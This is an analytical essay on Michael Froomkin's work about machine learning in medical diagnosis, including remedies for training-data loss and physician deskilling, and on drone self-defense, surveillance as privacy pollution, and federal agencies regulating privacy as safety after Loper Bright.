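In March 2018 Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, published an unsigned note by a reader who was unconvinced by a draft of the article. The reader argued that nobody can remove doctors from diagnosis, because humans define the categories of disease and later judge whether each diagnosis was correct. The real problems would start when machines began recommending treatments without being able to explain why, and that seemed to be "far down the road". The note's "Should-Read" label suggests that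 it was written by the economist Brad DeLong, who once wrote a paper with Froomkin and whom the article thanks for advice, but this is only a guess.

The objection is right about some diagnoses. If the machine reports a tumor and a surgeon finds healthy tissue, someone will notice the error. But a patient whose scan is marked clear usually has no surgery, so a missed tumor may not be discovered for years, and some slow-growing tumors are never discovered because the patient dies of something else first. In radiology, the "correct" answers in the training data are also often the opinions of a panel of physicians, so checking the machine would depend on the same specialists who may have become scarce. The note is more persuasive about timing, because there are still enough radiologists to do this work.

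He, Xiang and colleagues have since tested what happens when medical models learn from their own output, in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026). They trained language models on real clinical documents, had them write new ones, trained the next generation only on those, and repeated the process. With 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Across the study's experiments, the rate of false reassurance, where a report misses a dangerous condition and says all is well, tripled to 40%.

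This is much worse than the stall that Froomkin and his coauthors feared, but the experiment was also much harsher than anything a hospital is likely to do. Each new generation of models was trained without any real documents. The models were also writing text, whereas in Froomkin and his coauthors' closed loop the scans would still come from real patients and only the diagnoses would come from a machine. Rare findings vanished while common ones survived, which seems the most relevant result because a radiologist is most needed for the rare ones. He and colleagues also found that adding more machine-written data didn't help, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved the variety. This supports Froomkin and his coauthors' view that a machine needs a continuing supply of information from outside the loop, though it doesn't show how much.

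### The remedies they reject

Any remedy has to address costs as well as the law. Even if malpractice law stopped favoring the machine, insurers could still insist on it because it was cheaper. The authors therefore reject a broad exception to malpractice law under which failing to use ML would never be negligent. The exception would leave the financial pressure in place while removing a reason to give patients the better diagnosis. They reject a return to the locality rule for similar reasons.

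The authors think the companies that sell the machines might solve the problem themselves, since they need good training data, but wouldn't rely on this to protect public health. The companies could employ doctors to shadow the machine and make their own diagnoses for comparison. However, it could be years between one generation of scanners and the next, and the companies would have to keep paying the doctors throughout. Good doctors would also have to choose this work over treating patients.

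Another option is to keep a control group of patients whom doctors diagnose without ML. But if the machine is better, the control group gets worse care, and nobody knows how large the group should be or how long the experiment should last. Dividing patients among several machines, each with its own data, avoids these problems but leaves each machine with less data.

The authors prefer several different AIs, all trained on the same complete data. Weather forecasters already do something like this when they combine several models to predict a hurricane's path. The obstacles are mostly economic. High development costs favor a single dominant supplier, and companies that hold medical data want to keep it to themselves. The government might have to force them to license it. Courts would also have to decide whether a doctor must consult more than one AI, and who is liable for choosing between them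 when their diagnoses differ.

More transparent machines would help doctors spot mistakes. Some systems already give a confidence score with each answer so that a doctor can check the doubtful ones first. This works only if the scores accurately reflect when the machine might be wrong. Transparency also stops helping once the machine is so good that doctors have nothing to add.

A tax on ML could make human doctors more competitive, but patients would pay more, and some would lose access to a better diagnosis. The authors are more interested in using such a tax to fund a small corps of expert radiologists, perhaps at the National Institutes of Health or in teaching hospitals. The corps would monitor the machines, label new training data and do research. It would cost much less than preserving the whole profession. The authors' main doubt is that, without a market for these experts, the government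 would have trouble deciding how many it needed, recruiting them and training them. That seems a weaker objection than the ones they raise against the other remedies, since governments set the size of research programs all the time.

Finally, they consider a narrow exception to malpractice law. Doctors would still have to consult the machine, but overruling it would count as malpractice only if the decision was grossly negligent. Failing to overrule it when they should have would still be malpractice. The exception would remove much of the legal risk that discourages doctors from using their own judgment, and it would give future machines human decisions to learn from. The authors think it might also make doctors too willing to overrule the machine.

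### Requiring both the machine and the doctor

The authors themselves propose that a statute or court decision set the standard of care as ML plus meaningful human review, in which a physician actually examines the diagnosis and has the power to overrule it. A hospital could not rely on the machine alone, however accurate it became. Overruling the machine would not automatically breach the standard of care, but the doctor would still have to show that the decision was reasonable. The authors think this would produce a better rate of overruling than the narrow exception, because doctors would remain liable for ordinary carelessness.

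They admit that "meaningful" is vague and would leave courts to work out the details case by case. If courts require little, a hospital could comply by employing the same overloaded reviewers the authors warn about.

The authors acknowledge that hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor, and that some patients might not be able to afford care that a machine alone could have provided. They also say that the rule has a "whiff of the Luddite" about it and should not be permanent. They compare it to the requirement that airliners have human pilots even though the autopilot can do much of the flying.

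But a doctor's review may also make diagnoses less accurate. Suppose that a machine reads 10,000 scans and a doctor reviews them all, fixing 30% of the machine's errors but wrongly overruling 2% of its correct diagnoses.

| | Machine is 95% accurate | Machine is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the doctor fixes | 150 | 30 |
| Correct diagnoses the doctor spoils | 190 | 198 |
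| Correct diagnoses without review | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Correct diagnoses after review | 9,460 | 9,732 |

The doctor's review adds a net 40 wrong diagnoses with the less accurate machine and 168 with the better one. The doctor is equally skilled in both cases, but the better machine leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct diagnoses to spoil. To do no net harm, the doctor could wrongly overrule at most about 1.6% of correct diagnoses in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

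These patients would be harmed for the sake of training future machines, and the benefit to training might be small. The authors point out that an override is useful for training only if the doctor was right. The review produces 150 useful corrections with the first machine but only 30 with the second, so the supply shrinks as the machine improves. Only 13% of the 228 overrides of the second machine are right, so a new machine trained on all of them would mostly learn errors. Someone would have to find out which were right, perhaps with a biopsy or years of follow-up. The authors concede that they can't be confident the rule would produce enough good data.

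The hospital could reduce the harm by sending every disagreement to a second doctor before changing the diagnosis. In the first case this would mean rereading only 340 of the 10,000 scans. The result also depends on the reviewer's error rates. If the doctor corrected 60% of the errors and wrongly changed only 0.5% of the correct diagnoses, the review would help patients with either machine, though the net gain in the second case would be only about 10 patients. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how good the reviewers are, and on whether they stay good after years of working with a machine.

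### Whether reviewers would keep their skills

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced this software in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

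The study was not randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and changes in patient mix as other possible explanations for the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced doctors did better with the software but showed no significant gain or loss once they stopped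 using it. Some of them performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. When the researchers measured the doctors' unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore be real but temporary. That would be a problem for the proposal to keep a physician in the diagnosis, because a doctor whom the law required to review a machine's diagnoses would never stop working with the machine.

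Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after the software arrived, although the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared only six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. In all these studies, doctors still perform the whole examination themselves. A radiologist who mostly approves a machine's answers gets less practice, so the colonoscopy studies may understate the risk.

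### Where doctors are already optional

Some hospital leaders already see a case for letting AI read certain scans alone. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network in New York, said that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients, matching a radiologist. *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by the software company Rad AI, quotes this as a narrow claim, well short of replacing radiologists. The figure covers only scans that really were negative, so it doesn't show how often AI would clear a patient who had a disease. A hospital would need to know that before letting AI read alone, because those errors take the longest to surface.

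American law partly protects doctors' role. Froomkin and colleagues note that in many states, a service offering AI treatment directly to patients could be accused of practicing medicine without a license. Many states also limit what less-trained staff can do in a physician's place. But these rules mainly protect the doctor who treats the patient, not the specialist who reads the scan. The eye-screening program IDx-DR already works without a specialist. In their conclusion, the authors call for a human to be meaningfully involved "in all cases". Taken literally, that would put a doctor back into this screening and remove much of the reason for using the program.

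## Drones, personal data and the agencies that could regulate them

Much of Froomkin's work on drones and surveillance is about people who don't know what the machines around them are doing. A homeowner, for example, usually can't tell what a passing drone has recorded. Froomkin's earlier proposals would make the machines' owners disclose more. Later he and his coauthors turned to federal safety agencies, which could order companies to change their products.

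### A camera drone over a garden

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), Froomkin and Zak Colangelo, a Miami lawyer, ask when someone may use force against a trespassing or spying machine. They start from the law of self-help, which lets people protect themselves with force reasonable for the harm they face, without waiting for the police or a court. A robot is property, so someone who reasonably fears injury from one may do things to it that would be unlawful against a human attacker. Someone protecting only property generally can't cause more damage than that property is worth. Froomkin and Colangelo also explained these rules in *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a 2014 summary of their draft published by The Volokh Conspiracy.

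Suppose a camera drone is flying 40 feet above a suburban garden where a woman is sunbathing. She may knock it down if it is about to hit her. If it is only crossing the garden, it does almost no damage, so she may not destroy a $1,000 drone to stop it. Shooting it would also endanger the neighbors, and Froomkin and Colangelo say an overflight alone never justifies shooting in an urban area. It wouldn't justify shooting in the countryside either, because the drone would still be worth more than the damages for the trespass.

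A drone flying over private land may not be trespassing. Landowners' rights once extended upward without limit, but that rule ended with air travel. Airplanes don't trespass if they obey the federal height rules, which usually require them to fly at 500 feet or higher. When the paper was written, nobody had settled how low a drone could legally fly.

The camera strengthens the woman's case because she can't tell whether the drone is filming her or what its operator would do with the pictures, and it will be gone before the police arrive. The draft therefore argues for a broad right to defend one's privacy when the risk to bystanders is small. She could be wrong about the drone and still be within her rights, because the legal test is what a reasonable person would have believed with the same information. In a passage quoted by DroneLife (2014), the draft says victims of robotic trespass may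 often use force "in the absence of persuasive notice that the robot is harmless". So if she pulled the drone down with a net and its camera turned out to be off, she might not have to pay for it.

She would also have to guess what the drone was worth. In the GE interview, Froomkin pointed out the odd result that "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it". Manufacturers could protect their drones by making them look expensive.

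Calo, who co-founded We Robot with Froomkin, is more cautious about self-help. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land*, he said that tort law generally "frowns on self-help" and that a drone would probably have to physically threaten a person or property before anyone could safely destroy it. In *Joe v. McBay*, a California small-claims court held that a man had acted unreasonably in having his son shoot down a neighbor's drone, whether or not it was over his land. Froomkin objected in *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015) that the location matters, and that the shooter should pay if the drone was not over his land. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one is consistent with Froomkin's view that an overflight alone is not enough to justify self-help.

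Federal law is a bigger problem for the woman in the garden, because it makes willfully damaging or destroying an aircraft a crime. *Safety as Privacy* (2022), by Froomkin, Arencibia and Colangelo-Trenner, recounts that the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 defined an aircraft as any contrivance "invented, used, or designed" for flight. That definition is broad enough to include a camera drone. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Drone Self-Defense and the Law* (2015) argued that jamming a drone or pointing a laser at it would be illegal too. Froomkin and Colangelo write mainly about tort law and acknowledge that regulations may override it. Their argument could help the woman avoid paying for the drone, but it might not protect her from prosecution.

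They would rather prevent the confrontation. Most of the trouble comes from uncertainty about what a robot can do, so they propose banning armed robots and requiring mobile ones to carry lights and markings. The markings would show, for instance, whether a drone has a camera or can capture sound or wifi signals. Each robot would also have a registered number, like a car's, and each drone would carry a radio chip that identifies it from a distance. If the owner declared in a standard form that the robot was harmless, the law would presume that attacking it was unreasonable. They would punish false declarations as fraud or worse, since even a few liars could make people distrust every marked drone.

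The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since adopted part of this. It requires owners to register most drones over 250 grams, and since September 2022 most manufacturers have had to build in equipment that transmits a drone's identity, location and altitude. *Safety as Privacy* objects that this information is for law enforcement, not the public. It could help the police find the operator afterward, but the woman still wouldn't know whether the drone had a camera.

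In a Wall Street Journal debate he described in *Drone Debate*, Froomkin went further and argued that drones should not fly over private property without the inhabitant's consent. He feared they would endanger privacy and erode Fourth Amendment rights. Calo argued for allowing overflights in order to encourage innovation. Froomkin's rule would be much easier for the woman to apply, but a delivery company might need permission from every household along a route.

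### Treating surveillance as pollution

People can see a drone overhead, but they rarely notice the sensors and phone trackers that follow them through a city. Froomkin wrote in *New Privacy Paper* (2014) that US law has "remarkably little to say" about mass surveillance in public. In the finished article, *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015), he compares the problem with the pollution of the 1960s. A factory that dumps waste in a river harms people downstream, and economists call that harm an externality. A company or city that fills a street with sensors does the same to passers-by. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) applies a similar comparison to leaks such as the Equifax breach, in which thieves took financial files on 143 million consumers.

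Froomkin would require a Privacy Impact Notice from anyone planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces. He models the proposal on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires an environmental impact statement before certain projects can go ahead. The notice would have to disclose the full scope of the surveillance and its likely effect on privacy. If it was incomplete, opponents could sue and perhaps delay the project. This would give planners a reason to study the effects in advance, and fear of bad publicity might persuade them to collect less data. Safe harbors would exempt many legitimate projects from the full procedure, and the notices would eventually expire.

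Froomkin deliberately leaves the scope of his proposal open. The mildest version would cover only government projects outside intelligence, while the broadest would also include private companies, social networks and the National Security Agency's collection of phone calls and emails. He considers expanding the privacy assessments that federal agencies already carry out, redefining "pollution" to include the destruction of privacy, and passing a new law.

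Froomkin anticipates the objections that paperwork doesn't stop surveillance and that the First Amendment protects data collection. A city could, for example, publish an accurate notice about a thousand new cameras and then install them all. He admits that environmental impact statements may be out of fashion, but says they taught the public, officials and builders about environmental harm when regulation was new. He argues that privacy regulation in the United States is still at that stage, and that lawmakers need to know who is being watched before they can make a case for limits.

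This is a good argument for finding out about hidden surveillance, but a weaker one for expecting the notices to reduce it. Website privacy policies are a discouraging precedent. *Safety as Privacy* cites an estimate that the average person would need 201 hours a year to read all those they agree to. Impact notices have an advantage, because a journalist or campaign group could read one on everyone's behalf and challenge it in court. But the lawsuit would be about incomplete disclosure, so the city might lose, publish a longer notice and install the cameras anyway.

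### Consent to uses nobody can foresee

Notices are even less useful when the people collecting the data don't know what they will do with it. American privacy law relies heavily on "notice and choice", in which a company or researcher tells people how it will use their information and they agree or refuse. In *Big Data: Destroyer of Informed Consent*, Froomkin (2018) argues that large-scale data analysis makes this impossible, because one of its purposes is to find patterns that nobody expected.

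Suppose a hospital collects blood samples and medical records for research on heart disease, and ten years later an analysis by software shows that the same data also predict dementia. The patients never agreed to that prediction, which an insurer might want to see. A longer consent form wouldn't have helped, because the researchers didn't foresee the prediction either.

Froomkin mainly criticizes the 2019 revision of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. The old rule required researchers to get informed consent before collecting and using identifiable health information. The revision lets subjects give "broad consent" to future research nobody has yet planned. Froomkin thinks the old standard, though imperfect, was a model for other kinds of data collection, so weakening it will do harm outside medicine.

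He also doubts that removing names solves the problem. The revised rule allows researchers to store and reuse supposedly anonymous tissue samples, but these contain DNA, which current or foreseeable technology might trace back to the donor. Barocas and Nissenbaum had already argued in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) that both consent and anonymity have inherent limits.

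Defenders of the revision say that "data saves lives". Froomkin replies that even if this is true of publicly funded health research, the rule's effects will spread to other fields. His reply doesn't settle what health researchers should do, and his article on medical AI makes that question harder. It favors training several competing systems on the same complete data, and patients could hardly foresee every use of that data. Vayena and Blasimme (2018), in *Health Research with Big Data*, call for systemic oversight of such research, which could continue long after a patient has signed a consent form, when unexpected uses appear.

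Consumers also have a problem Froomkin calls "privacy myopia". They value each fact about themselves separately, although a data broker will combine them. Someone might give away a thousand facts that seem worth a cent each, and the broker gets a profile worth far more than $10. Better disclosure may not correct this, and *Safety as Privacy* concludes that regulators may have to ban some practices.

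### Privacy as a safety problem

The legal case for such bans begins with *Privacy as Safety* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2020). In *New Article* (2020), their announcement of the draft, they complain that public officials emphasize the dangers of privacy while privacy scholars say little about how it keeps people safe. Some American laws already protect privacy for the sake of safety. Witness protection hides people from those who might kill them, other laws conceal personal details of judges and jurors, and some rules shelter lottery winners from publicity. *Privacy as Safety* also counts psychological and economic security as safety, along with the ability to exercise political rights without fear.

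Connected devices create new dangers. In a 2011 experiment described in *Safety as Privacy*, a hacker could easily have made an insulin pump give its user a fatal dose. Two researchers later took over a Jeep traveling at 70 miles per hour on a highway and stopped it. Violent former partners have used drones to watch and frighten their victims. Privacy can also protect the stalker, which is one reason *Safety as Privacy* argues that drone owners should be identifiable.

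*Safety as Privacy* argues that six federal agencies could act on these dangers without waiting for Congress. Its authors would probably prefer a general privacy law like the European Union's, but they don't expect one soon.

| Agency | What its statute covers | A rule it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Require an easy way to switch off a device's sensors |
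| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Unreasonable risks of injury from products | Require independent security tests of connected products |
| FDA | Safety and effectiveness of medical devices | Turn its cybersecurity advice into requirements |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Motor vehicle safety, including "nonoperational safety" | Let drivers refuse some data collection |
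| FAA | Safety in air travel | Ban low-altitude surveillance of private property without consent |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Safe and healthful working conditions | Limit biometric surveillance of employees |

The argument is strongest for the insulin pump and the Jeep, where poor security can kill someone. It is weaker for an employer that photographs staff through their laptop cameras, because a judge might not call that unsafe, even if it is intrusive and stressful.

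### The agencies after *Loper Bright*

The weight of that judge's opinion has changed since 2022. For forty years, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have preferred another. *Safety as Privacy* argued that its broad reading of "safety" should probably win under ordinary interpretation, and would certainly win under *Chevron* if no major question was involved.

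The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. The 2022 article had warned that its arguments might end up in "the storage locker of history" if the Court approved only regulations that a statute had clearly foreseen. *Loper Bright* didn't go that far, but it took away the article's fallback, so an agency now has to convince the court that its reading is the best one.

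The FTC is probably in the best position to regulate, because Congress expressly authorized it to make rules defining unfair and deceptive practices, and *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give agencies such discretion. However, the FTC must follow an unusually slow procedure and show that the practice is widespread. The FDA no longer needs to interpret its authority creatively to do much of what the paper proposed, because Congress passed cybersecurity requirements for connected medical devices in December 2022.

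NHTSA can make a good case for rules against hacking a car's brakes. Its authority over the sale of drivers' location data is more doubtful, because its statute is mainly about accidents. The CPSC's statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". The authors read "personal injury" broadly enough to include some nonphysical harm, but a court could easily limit it to bodily harm.

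Some agencies' past statements could also make it harder for them to regulate privacy. The FAA has called privacy "beyond the scope" of its drone rules, and the CPSC has said it doesn't treat data privacy as a product hazard unless there is an associated risk of injury. Courts tend to give more weight to interpretations that an agency has held consistently, so either agency would have to explain why it had changed its position.

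Even a plausible reading might fail under the separate "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for rules of vast economic or political significance. The authors think their proposals are too modest to trigger it. That seems right for a warning light on a drone, but it is less certain for limits on surveillance in every American workplace. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's requirement for COVID vaccination or testing partly because it affected so many employees.

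An agency must also be willing to act. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, petitioned the FAA to address drone privacy. The FAA replied that privacy was "not an immediate safety concern". EPIC sued, with Froomkin as an adviser. In 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the FAA should have acted, because EPIC lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

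The FTC has been more active, mostly through cases against individual companies. *Safety as Privacy* describes how a Washington Post reporter discovered in 2019 that a 2017 Chevrolet was recording his location and sending General Motors reports on how he accelerated and braked. In January 2025 the FTC accused GM of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without their informed consent. Its final order, issued a year later, bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The FTC didn't need a new interpretation of "safety" to do this, but the order doesn't bind other carmakers.
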